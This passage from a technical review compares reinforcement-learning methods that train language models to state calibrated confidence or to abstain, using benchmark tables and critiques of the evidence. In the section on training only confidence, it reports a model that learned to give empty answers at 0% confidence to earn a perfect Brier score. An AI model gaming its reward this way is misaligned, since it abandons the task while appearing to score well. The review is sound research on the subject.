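However, DCPO's confidence reward can encourage a model to overstate its confidence, because it uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Ma and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best stated confidence equals, on average, the model's accuracy on the question. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and cannot tell which of its answers are right. In a large group, DCPO's target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 80%.

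Squaring the distance would fix this, but the target itself would still be a problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, which borrows DCPO's separate advantages and its mixed target, proves that the best confidence under a squared loss lies between the chance that the particular answer is right and the model's average accuracy on the question. If a model solves a question half the time but can tell that one answer is 90% likely to be right, the best confidence to state is 72.5% with equal mixing and groups of eight answers. Average confidence across all answers to the question would still match accuracy, but confidence in individual answers would be too close to the average.

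Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, object to the mixture on similar grounds. The chance of solving a question and the chance that a finished answer is right are different quantities, and the model has more information when it estimates the second. They train models to give one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. They score the first against the group's accuracy and the second against the single outcome.

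### Results with and without separation

Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after DCPO, 60.4% after correctness-only training, and 56.5% after Ma and colleagues' own run of RLCR. On three programming benchmarks, the averages were 51.5% for DCPO and 51.4% for correctness-only training, and DCPO reduced ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. Ma and colleagues then changed one component at a time and repeated the mathematics tests.

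| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target uses only the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Target uses only the single outcome | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Rewards not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Confidence trained after correctness | 56.3% | 0.223 |

The drop from 60.8% to 57.3% without separation is the most direct evidence that combining the rewards lowers accuracy, but it is not strong evidence. Ma and colleagues give only one figure for each version, and four of the five benchmarks are sets of 30 to 45 competition problems. The AIME contest has 30 problems in each of the two test years, so one problem moves the overall average by 0.67 points, and the whole difference amounts to about five AIME problems.

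The ablation's ECE of 0.258 is also surprisingly high. RLCR combines its rewards too, but its ECE was 0.139 in the same experiments. Combining the rewards therefore does not ruin calibration by itself, and some of the ablation's miscalibration may come from applying DCPO's particular confidence reward to whole attempts.

Finlay's group combined their rewards instead of separating them. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the equally weighted sum of a correctness reward, a formatting reward and two calibration rewards. On a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers, the model's accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best method they compared, and its ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence. They found that including the first confidence reward with the others from the start made optimisation difficult, so they trained that confidence alone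 for a fixed number of steps before adding the other rewards. This suggests that the rewards can interfere with each other, but that changing the training schedule may be enough to manage the interference.

DCPO has also done worse when other researchers tested it. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the same dataset for the same 120 steps. On the same five benchmarks, DCPO reached 58.8% and correctness-only training 63.8%. With Qwen3-14B, DCPO was four points behind on the 2024 AIME and one point behind on both the 2025 AIME and MATH-500. Ma and colleagues' accuracy figures for that larger model were almost equal, averaging 64.5% for DCPO and 64.3% for correctness-only training.

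Part of the five-point gap may come from the output format. When Ni's group asked the correctness-only model to write a confidence beside its answer, as the DCPO model does, its accuracy fell from 63.8% to 60.2%, only 1.4 points above DCPO's. This comparison is not entirely fair either, because the correctness-only model had not been trained to use that format.

### Training only the confidence of a finished model

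Another way to separate the goals is to finish correctness training first and then reward only the confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, starting from a model they had already trained only for correctness and using the Brier score as the only reward. When they applied the reward to the whole response, the model quickly learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it zero accuracy and a perfect Brier score. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08.

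That ECE makes the result look better than it is. The AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR at almost the same accuracy, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than the model would get by stating 62% confidence in every answer.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea with far more success, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, and questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model first generated an answer, which the training program treated as part of the prompt. The model then wrote a confidence from 0 to 10, and only the confidence tokens received a reward. Accuracy stayed at 63.1% after training, while ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

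Their reward was the logarithmic score, which fails the test in Lemma 2. That does not matter here, because the reward never affects which answer the model chooses. Separating the two goals therefore protects accuracy and also allows a wider range of scoring rules.

Damani and colleagues offer two explanations for their weaker result. The first is that correctness-only training may leave a model with too little variety in its outputs to be a good starting point for further reinforcement learning. The second, which is also their reply to the case for separation, is that training both skills together may help each of them because the two gradients complement each other. Their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, since the confidence-only model and the RLCR model differ both in their starting point and in whether they learned the two skills together. The success with Llama fits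 the first explanation somewhat better, because that model had not been through correctness-only training on the task and learned informative confidence without joint training.

Ma and colleagues also tested later calibration by training their correctness-only model for another 80 steps with only a Brier reward. Accuracy was 56.3% and ECE was 0.223 (last row of the ablation table). They take this as a sign that late calibration damages reasoning the model has already learned. But they do not mention masking the answers in this experiment, and without a mask, a Brier reward alone encourages deliberately wrong answers, as Damani's group saw. The result is therefore weak evidence against training only the confidence tokens.

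### Separate predictors of correctness

Using a separate network to estimate confidence cannot lower the answering model's accuracy, so the question is how good the estimates are. The table compares the HotpotQA classifier from Damani and colleagues with their other approaches, including confidence-only training.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
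| Correctness, then confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Correctness, plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

On mathematics, the classifier did better than RLCR. Both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. RLCR closed that gap only after first training on 500 example analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model.

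A linear probe, a simple formula that predicts correctness from the answering model's internal activations, needs much less compute. Damani's probe had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA but an AUROC of only 0.55. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' comparison, a trained probe had a slightly better ECE on TriviaQA than their own method (0.019 against 0.023) and an AUROC of 0.82. The probe transferred less well than their method to medical exam questions, with an ECE of 0.21 against 0.11.

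Ma and colleagues were more pessimistic. The small classifier they trained after correctness-only training had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575 on mathematics. They infer that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations so much that later calibration cannot work well. But their classifier did not use those representations as input, only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

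Ni and colleagues did use the internal representations, and their results support the opposite conclusion. They saved the answers that Qwen3-8B produced during correctness-only training, along with its final-layer activations. They then trained a small four-layer network to predict from the activations whether each answer was right. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the network had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.90, better than either RLCR or DCPO in the same study. It took about 15 seconds to train and adds about 0.2 milliseconds to each answer. Even when Ni's group trained it only on new answers from the finished model, as Ma's group had trained their classifier, it had an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.87.

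The version trained on answers from throughout the run also transferred better to factual questions. Its ECE was 0.104 when the training labels accounted for how often the model solved each question, compared with 0.176 for the version trained only on the finished model's answers. This may be because the earlier answers include more mistakes. The result is relevant to Damani's reply, because one of their explanations for RLCR's good performance on new tasks is that its confidence has to keep adapting as accuracy improves. Ni's network gets a similar benefit without sharing parameters with the answering model.

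The approach requires access to the model's activations, so users of a commercial model cannot apply it themselves. It also does not change the model's stated confidence, which will still be near certainty when a user asks how sure it is.

### Whether a mask separates goals that share parameters

DCPO's mask determines which tokens each reward acts on, but both rewards still change the same parameters. Making "0.2" more likely after a certain answer changes weights throughout the network, which the model also uses to reason about problems. To first order, a confidence update changes accuracy by an amount proportional to the inner product of the accuracy gradient and the confidence-token gradient. This inner product would be zero if separate parameters controlled answers and confidence, but with shared parameters it can be positive or negative, even with the mask. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*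 uses its own version of this arrangement, in which the two losses "share parameters but no credit".

In their appendix, Ma and colleagues varied λ, which affects only the target for the confidence tokens. If the mask isolated the answers completely, accuracy would not depend on λ.

| λ (share of group accuracy in the target) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
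| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Accuracy varied by 2.4 points, which weakens the case for DCPO. Either the confidence reward affects the answers despite the mask, which means the mask does not work as intended, or the results vary by a couple of points from run to run for unrelated reasons. In the second case, the 3.5 points that separation appears to gain are not far above the noise.

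Ni and colleagues argue that calibration training still affects reasoning despite the mask. In their DCPO run, accuracy fell from 62.2% at step 80 to 58.8% at step 120, while ECE improved from 0.220 to 0.139. This would be expected if calibration interfered with reasoning, but it could also be chance, since it comes from a single run on small benchmarks. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments, where the reward acted only on confidence tokens, accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +1.4 points across four other models, so any interference was small and had no consistent direction. However, they trained for only two epochs and adjusted only a small set of added weights (LoRA), so their training may have been less able to change the answers than DCPO's.

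Research on other skills suggests that interference can be hard to spot in gradients. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports that, in models learning to reason and to call outside tools such as search engines, the gradients from reasoning tokens and tool-use tokens were nearly at right angles. A small step for one skill should therefore hardly affect the other, but the two skills still interfered, mainly on questions where the model was already good at both. Stating confidence may be different, since writing one number is much simpler than using a tool.

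Some evidence suggests that calibration training can leave reasoning mostly unchanged. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines a model's internal state, layer by layer, at the point where it writes its confidence. Calibration training mainly sharpened the late layers, which is consistent with a model that already had a signal of its own correctness and learned to report it better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy information and stated confidence lie along almost unrelated directions in a model's activations, so training could in principle adjust the confidence without changing the accuracy signal. But when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, as it does under both RLCR and DCPO, the two directions became strongly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63.

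## The view that confidence rewards can raise accuracy

Some researchers expect a confidence reward to improve a model's answers as well as its calibration. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model that learns to rank its own attempts also learns to reason better. This is plausible partly because correctness-only GRPO provides no learning signal when the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, and a confidence term can make their rewards differ. That helps accuracy only if the difference favours better reasoning. In a group of eight wrong attempts, RLCR gives the highest reward to the least confident one, which teaches the model nothing about how to solve the problem.

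### Rewarding confidence gaps within a chain of reasoning

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, tie the extra reward more closely to problem solving. In their method, RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), the training program cuts each attempt's reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately, four times at each cut. The share of right answers estimates how well the reasoning so far supports the correct answer. A small two-layer network, the probe, reads the model's internal activations at the cut and outputs a confidence. It learns to predict that share, and its gradients do not change the main model.

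A stage is promising if at least half of its forced answers are right. The reward is then

R = ±1 for the final answer + 0.1 × (average confidence at promising stages − average confidence at unpromising stages)

Suppose the forced answers at four cuts are right 0%, 25%, 75% and 100% of the time, and the probe's confidences are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Confidence averages 0.8 at the two more accurate cuts and 0.25 at the other two, so the gap is 0.55. With a weight of 0.1, this adds 0.055 to the reward. Since the rewards for a right and a wrong final answer differ by 2, that weight is equivalent to only k = 0.05 on RLCR's scale.

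Wang and colleagues argue that requiring confidences to be in the right order constrains the model less than requiring each one to match a target, which leaves it more freedom to improve its answers. However, their reward depends on more than order. If an attempt has no unpromising stages, the program subtracts nothing, so an attempt that is promising throughout at a confidence of 0.8 gets a margin of 0.8 instead of 0.55. An attempt with no promising stages gets a negative margin. The reward therefore also encourages getting close to the answer early. In a group where every final answer is wrong, an attempt that was on the right track for a while can score above one that never was, which could plausibly improve accuracy on hard problems.

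The table compares variants of the extra reward, all with the same weight, for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of competition problems.

| Extra reward | AIME24 accuracy | AIME25 accuracy | OlympiadBench accuracy | AIME24 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correctness only) | 47.9% | 37.3% | 56.6% | 0.108 |
| Confidence gap between stages (RLCM) | 49.2% | 36.0% | 56.0% | 0.061 |
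| Brier term at each stage | 49.3% | 35.0% | 54.9% | 0.064 |
| Brier term at the end only | 49.6% | 36.6% | 56.4% | 0.224 |
| Confidence at the end, paid only if right | 45.6% | 32.8% | 52.6% | 0.122 |

RLCM's gain on AIME24 is too small to count as evidence. Wang's group sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 problems, so 1.3 points is about 12 answers out of 960. Sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of up to 1.6 points. On AIME25, RLCM scored lower by the same amount. Over all five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM averaged 61.8% and correctness-only training 62.1%. The plain Brier term at the end also had slightly higher accuracy than RLCM on all three benchmarks in the table, so the results give no reason to think that rewarding order is better for accuracy, though it does look better for calibration.

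RLCM was ahead by less than a point on each of three other tests, which covered coding, logic and science. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a four-billion-parameter model, RLCM was ahead by 0.3 points on AIME24, 2.3 on AIME25 and 0.7 on the science test. These differences all favor RLCM, but most are tiny. The researchers gave both methods the same number of training updates, but RLCM used more computation because it generates four forced answers at every cut. They did not test whether correctness-only training would gain as much from spending the same computation on more attempts.

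### Ranking finished answers

Cui and colleagues compare whole answers instead of stages. Their method, RAC (ranking-aware calibration), trains models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and write a confidence. For each group of eight attempts, the program pairs every right attempt with every wrong one and gives each pair the penalty

max(0, 0.05 − (confidence of the right attempt − confidence of the wrong one))

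The penalty disappears once the right attempt is at least five points more confident than the wrong one. Each attempt's reward includes the penalties from all its pairs, with a weight of 0.2. A separate term penalises the model if its confidence on a question is not sufficiently lower with a damaged image than with a clean one. The accuracies below are averages over six benchmarks and several levels of image damage.

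| Model | Correctness only | With ranking term | With image-damage term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 54.4% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6% | 65.6% | 62.0% | 63.4% |

Gains of 3 to 12 points over six benchmarks would be well outside sampling noise, but there are reasons for caution. On both Qwen models, the ranking term raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points, and ECE and the Brier score by exactly 0.010, whether the images were clean, mildly damaged or severely damaged. Separately trained models rarely differ by such regular amounts, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers also picked the ranking weight that gave the best accuracy on this same average.

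In the InternVL result, the image-damage term alone raised accuracy by 8.2 points, even though it does not depend on whether an answer is right. The correctness-only run may therefore have been unusually weak. If so, much of the ranking term's 11.9-point gain could also come from making up for that weak baseline.

It is also unclear how the ranking term would improve answers. If all the attempts in a group are right or all are wrong, there are no pairs and the term is zero. It acts only on mixed groups, where the correctness reward already separates right from wrong. In the earlier group of eight, two right attempts and three wrong ones had 95% confidence, and the other three wrong ones had 20%. Each right attempt belongs to three penalised pairs and each confident wrong attempt to two. If the penalties add up, the right attempts lose 0.03 each, the confident wrong ones lose 0.02 each and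 the low-confidence wrong ones lose nothing. The term's direct effect here is to slightly favour wrong answers, although a correctness reward of 1 easily outweighs it. Any benefit would have to be indirect, for example if learning to tell good attempts from bad ones improved representations that the model also uses to solve problems.

The rise in ECE on the Qwen models is less surprising, because a ranking reward constrains the order of confidences but not their level. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 94% to its wrong ones gets nearly the full reward.

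### Using confidence to choose between attempts

Confidence can also raise accuracy after training, through the weighted vote that Damani and colleagues tested. Each answer's score is the sum of the confidences of the attempts that gave it. Suppose three attempts give answer A with confidences of 20%, 30% and 30%, and two give answer B with 70% and 80%. A wins a plain majority vote, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.8. In their tests, this method was more accurate than a plain majority vote, taking the most confident attempt, or weighting votes by the probability of the generated text.

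Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the model gives right attempts higher confidence than wrong attempts at the same question, and good calibration does not guarantee this. A model that states 60% for every attempt at a question and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its weighted vote is the same as a plain majority vote. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's confidence does at least vary between attempts. It varied noticeably more among 16 full attempts at each question than among 16 fresh analyses of a single fixed answer.

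Wang's group measured the size of the effect across their benchmarks:

| Training | Single attempt | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| RLCM | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| RLCR | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

Sampling more answers adds 9 to 11 points over a single attempt without using confidence, and this accounts for nearly all the improvement. Weighting the answers by confidence adds another 1.5 points for RLCM and 0.4 for the correctness-only model, whose confidences come from a probe trained afterwards. It subtracts 0.8 points for RLCR, whose confidences in this rerun were mostly near zero. If the average covers the five mathematics benchmarks equally, RLCM's gain from weighting is equivalent to only two or three AIME problems. Wang and colleagues report that weighting helps most on hard benchmarks, where attempts disagree more often,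 and makes little difference on MATH-500, where accuracy is already close to its ceiling.

### Paying the model to be certain

Another line of work rewards confidence itself, often without known answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which keeps GRPO but replaces the correctness reward with self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. The rationale is that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, so practising until they are confident should improve their reasoning. Entropy minimisation similarly rewards low entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) presents results from such methods as evidence that confidence works as a reward on its own.

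Confidence rewards differ from calibration rewards in that they never penalise overconfidence. Suppose a model receives a bonus of kc on top of the correctness reward, where c is its stated confidence and k is the weight of the bonus. If its answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p + kc, which is highest at c = 1 whatever the value of p. With k = 1, an answer that is 60% likely to be right and stated with full confidence has an expected reward of 1.6, while an answer that is 90% likely to be right and stated with 50% confidence has only 1.4. A Brier term would penalise the first answer for its overconfidence.

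A certainty reward can raise accuracy if a model's more certain responses are already more often right. Ma and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a small step towards greater certainty raises accuracy when certainty and correctness are positively correlated and lowers it when they are negatively correlated.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such training continues. Its theory uses a closely related reward, which gives 1 to each attempt that agrees with the majority. Each round of training, if it reached its optimum, would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous state. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64% after one round and 83% after two. If that answer is wrong and the right one starts at 35%,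 the right one would fall to 21% and then 10%. Real updates stop short of the optimum but move the probabilities in the same direction.

Their experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model fit this account. Training on majority agreement at first matched or beat training on the true answers, but later the agreement reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When He and colleagues tuned four settings across five certainty and agreement rewards, nearly every configuration eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward formula. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text.

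They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. Training on problems where the preferred answer was mostly wrong could still correct the model's answers to two other problems, so a gain on a test set does not necessarily mean that training rewarded right answers.

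Other reports of early gains followed by decline suggest that the pattern is not limited to one set-up. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which entropy and self-certainty rewards at first worked about as well as correctness rewards, but later left models worse than they were before training. More computation does not necessarily help. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that sampling more attempts for a majority-vote reward lowered average performance, which it attributes to the attempts agreeing more easily on wrong answers.

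Adding true correctness to the reward should prevent a full collapse, but a certainty bonus still does not appear to improve accuracy. The last row of the RLCM table reports a run that combined the two by rewarding the probe's confidence whenever the final answer was right. Accuracy was 2.3 to 4.5 points lower than with correctness-only training on all three benchmarks, though this is only one run.

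### Tying token probabilities to correctness

Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C2GSPG*, also use the model's token probabilities as its confidence, but they reward certainty only when the answer is right. Their confidence c is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in a response. C2GSPG adds a cross-entropy term, a version of the logarithmic score, which pushes c towards 1 for right responses and towards 0 for wrong ones. If m is the share of the group's attempts that are right, the size and direction of the push on a response are roughly

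[(z − m) + β(z − c)] / (1 − c)

where β here is the weight of the calibration term. In a group with 25% accuracy and β = 1, a wrong response with c = 0.9 gets a push of −11.5, compared with −2.5 without the calibration term. A wrong response with c = 0.5 gets only −1.5.

Liu and colleagues prove that (z − m) and (z − c) always have the same sign when rewards are 0 or 1, and conclude that the two goals never conflict. Ma and colleagues conclude the opposite, but about a different kind of confidence. A model can write "20%" after an answer without changing how often it gives that answer. Under C2GSPG, however, reducing confidence in a response means making its text less probable, so calibrating a wrong answer is the same as discouraging it. The proof also covers only one response at a time. Because responses share parameters, the two goals' gradients could still point in different directions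 when summed over a whole group.

Liu and colleagues report that their method, C2GSPG, has better accuracy and calibration than GRPO and several of its variants on logic puzzles and mathematics. C2GSPG also changes how the algorithm weights responses and drops the division by the standard deviation, so the accuracy gain may not come from the calibration term. In tests by Wang and colleagues, C2GSPG averaged 61.8% on mathematics and scored 32.6% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 62.1% and 47.6% for GRPO with the correctness reward. It was also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.232 on mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the many predictable tokens late in a long response dominate the average used to measure confidence, so almost every response looks confident.

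### Giving several answers with confidences

Puri and colleagues trained a model to give three different answers in one response. Their correctness reward is the number of right answers. The version with confidences subtracts the average Brier score of the three answers, so each answer effectively has a calibration weight of one third, well within the safe limit for the Brier term. They trained models with and without confidences in both the single-answer and three-answer formats, so the effects of the confidence term and the format can be separated. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, using the first one listed for the three-answer models.

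| Task | One answer, correctness only | One answer, with confidence | Three answers, correctness only | Three answers, with confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 50% | 55% | 42% | 43% |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 19% | 17% | 19% | 19% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 29% | 27% | 49% | 48% |

The 20-point gain on programming is much too large to be sampling noise, but confidence did not cause it, because the model trained without confidences did just as well. About six of the 20 points come from the prompt alone, since the model trained to give one answer scored 35% when asked for three. The gain also does not depend on more computation at test time. Three programs in one response took 235 tokens on average, compared with 512 for three separate responses.

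On medical diagnosis, the three-answer format lowered the accuracy of the first answer by 8 to 12 points. The reward may explain this: it counts right answers wherever they appear in the list, which gives the model no reason to put its best answer first. But the format raised the average number of correct diagnoses among the three from 0.62 to 0.79 without confidences and from 0.65 to 0.77 with them.

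The confidence term improved calibration. It reduced the first answer's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.16 to 0.01 on medical diagnosis and from 0.54 to 0.37 on programming. On HotpotQA the ECE fell only from 0.38 to 0.31, whereas the single-answer RLCR model had an ECE of 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the three-answer model tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, even though all three answers were wrong for more than 70% of the questions.

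## The view that models should be paid to abstain instead

A model can also express doubt by replying "I don't know" instead of stating its confidence as a number, and the training program can give that reply its own reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TruthRL* that this solves a problem calibration leaves open: a perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge.

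### Why scoring accuracy alone rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace confident falsehoods to two causes. Learning to predict the next word creates statistical pressure towards them, and tests that count only right answers then reward guessing. On such a test, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with success probability p scores p on average, so guessing beats abstaining unless p is zero.

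An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions. The preprint reports that an open model, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing earns an average of about 0.003 points on an accuracy test. The correctness reward encourages guessing in the same way.

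Telling a trained model that errors will be penalized does little to change this. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a stated penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions at any penalty, although between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. Some models did abstain more in response to penalties on harder, graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. DeepSeek-V3's response to one arithmetic problem mentioned the ambiguity and the penalty and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

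OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. To teach them this, training has to reward abstaining more than a bad guess.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs m. An answer with success probability p then earns on average

p − m(1 − p) = (1 + m)p − m

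This is positive, and so better than abstaining, only when

p > m / (1 + m)

With m = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with m = 4 it is 80%. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.2 on average at m = 1, so the model should give it. At m = 4 the same answer loses 1.0 on average, so the model should abstain. With m = 0 the threshold is zero and the reward is the ordinary correctness reward.

Under this scheme, a model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose, because abstaining always earns at least as much. The risk is that the model abstains too often. When p is below the threshold, the best expected reward is always 0. At m = 4, a model that improves from 20% to 60% on some type of problem therefore gains no reward, whereas under RLCR its expected reward would rise from 0.04 to 0.36.

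Abstention also makes a loss of accuracy harder to define. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. If it answers all 100, it gets 66 right. At m = 1 it should skip the 40 harder questions, which leaves it with 54 right answers, 12 fewer than before, but raises its accuracy on the questions it attempts from 66% to 90%. Its ability is the same in both cases. To test whether training has damaged that ability, researchers have to make the model answer every question.

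### Training with a fixed penalty

Wei and colleagues used m = 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages, and had a larger model judge the answers. They also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, which moves the threshold. The table gives results on CRAG, starting with a version that treats abstention as an error.

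| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Questions answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 99.8% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 84.6% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 68.2% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 76.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 76.2% |

Compared with the first row, TruthRL gave up 3.7 points of right answers and halved the wrong ones. Raising the abstention reward to 0.5 was more costly, removing 6.1 points of right answers and only 3.6 points of wrong ones. That is roughly what the threshold predicts. The two rewards disagree only about answers with a success probability between 50% and 75%, and about 63% of the answers lost in that step were right. (The comparison is rough, since each row is a separately trained model.)

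The losses were larger on questions unlike the training data. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 26.1% to 15.0% for the Llama model and from 22.8% to 8.4% for a Qwen2.5-7B model. Yet both models still answered too often to maximize their reward. They should have answered only when they were more likely than not to be right, but just under half of their answers were correct.

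Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and trained a separate model for each penalty. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 other problems.

| Penalty m | Threshold | Questions answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
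| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

At m = 1, the model's right answers fall by less than a point and its errors fall by nearly half. Going from m = 5 to m = 10 reduces right answers by 19 points and wrong ones by only 2.5, which makes sense only for someone who considers an error ten times as bad as a right answer is good. Accuracy on the attempted questions did not fall in any of these models.

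### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains one level of risk tolerance into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a target t in the prompt and asks the model to answer only if it is at least that confident. During training, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which sets the confidence threshold for answering exactly at t. For example, a target of 80% gives a penalty of 4.

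An earlier attempt at this by Wu and colleagues failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target. A paper by He and colleagues attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of eight attempts, two right and six wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 with a target of 50%, and 1 and −9 with a target of 90%. After the division, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

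Their method, RLEC, drops the division. Very high targets would then dominate training, so RLEC also gradually shrinks the rewards at high targets. It shrinks them by the same factor for every outcome, so the threshold doesn't change. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions answered fell from about 81% to 51%, and accuracy on those questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target but missed the highest one by nine points. It did far worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, where accuracy on attempted questions was on average 38 points below the target.

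The division probably does not fully explain earlier failures. Mohamadi and colleagues also put the penalty in the prompt, using a variant of GRPO that already omits the division. Their single model's abstention rate still moved by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. The model may have needed more training, since they trained for 150 steps and He's group trained for nearly 600.

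RLCR can serve the same purpose if an outside program discards every answer whose stated confidence is below the target. He and colleagues compared RLCR with RLEC using a score that gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, where t is the target. Averaged over all targets, this score is half the RLCR reward. RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236) and lower with a 4-billion-parameter one (0.214 against 0.235), but each figure comes from a single training run. RLEC offers finer control, since the RLCR model stated its confidence only in multiples of 0.1.

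### Whether abstaining stops a model from learning

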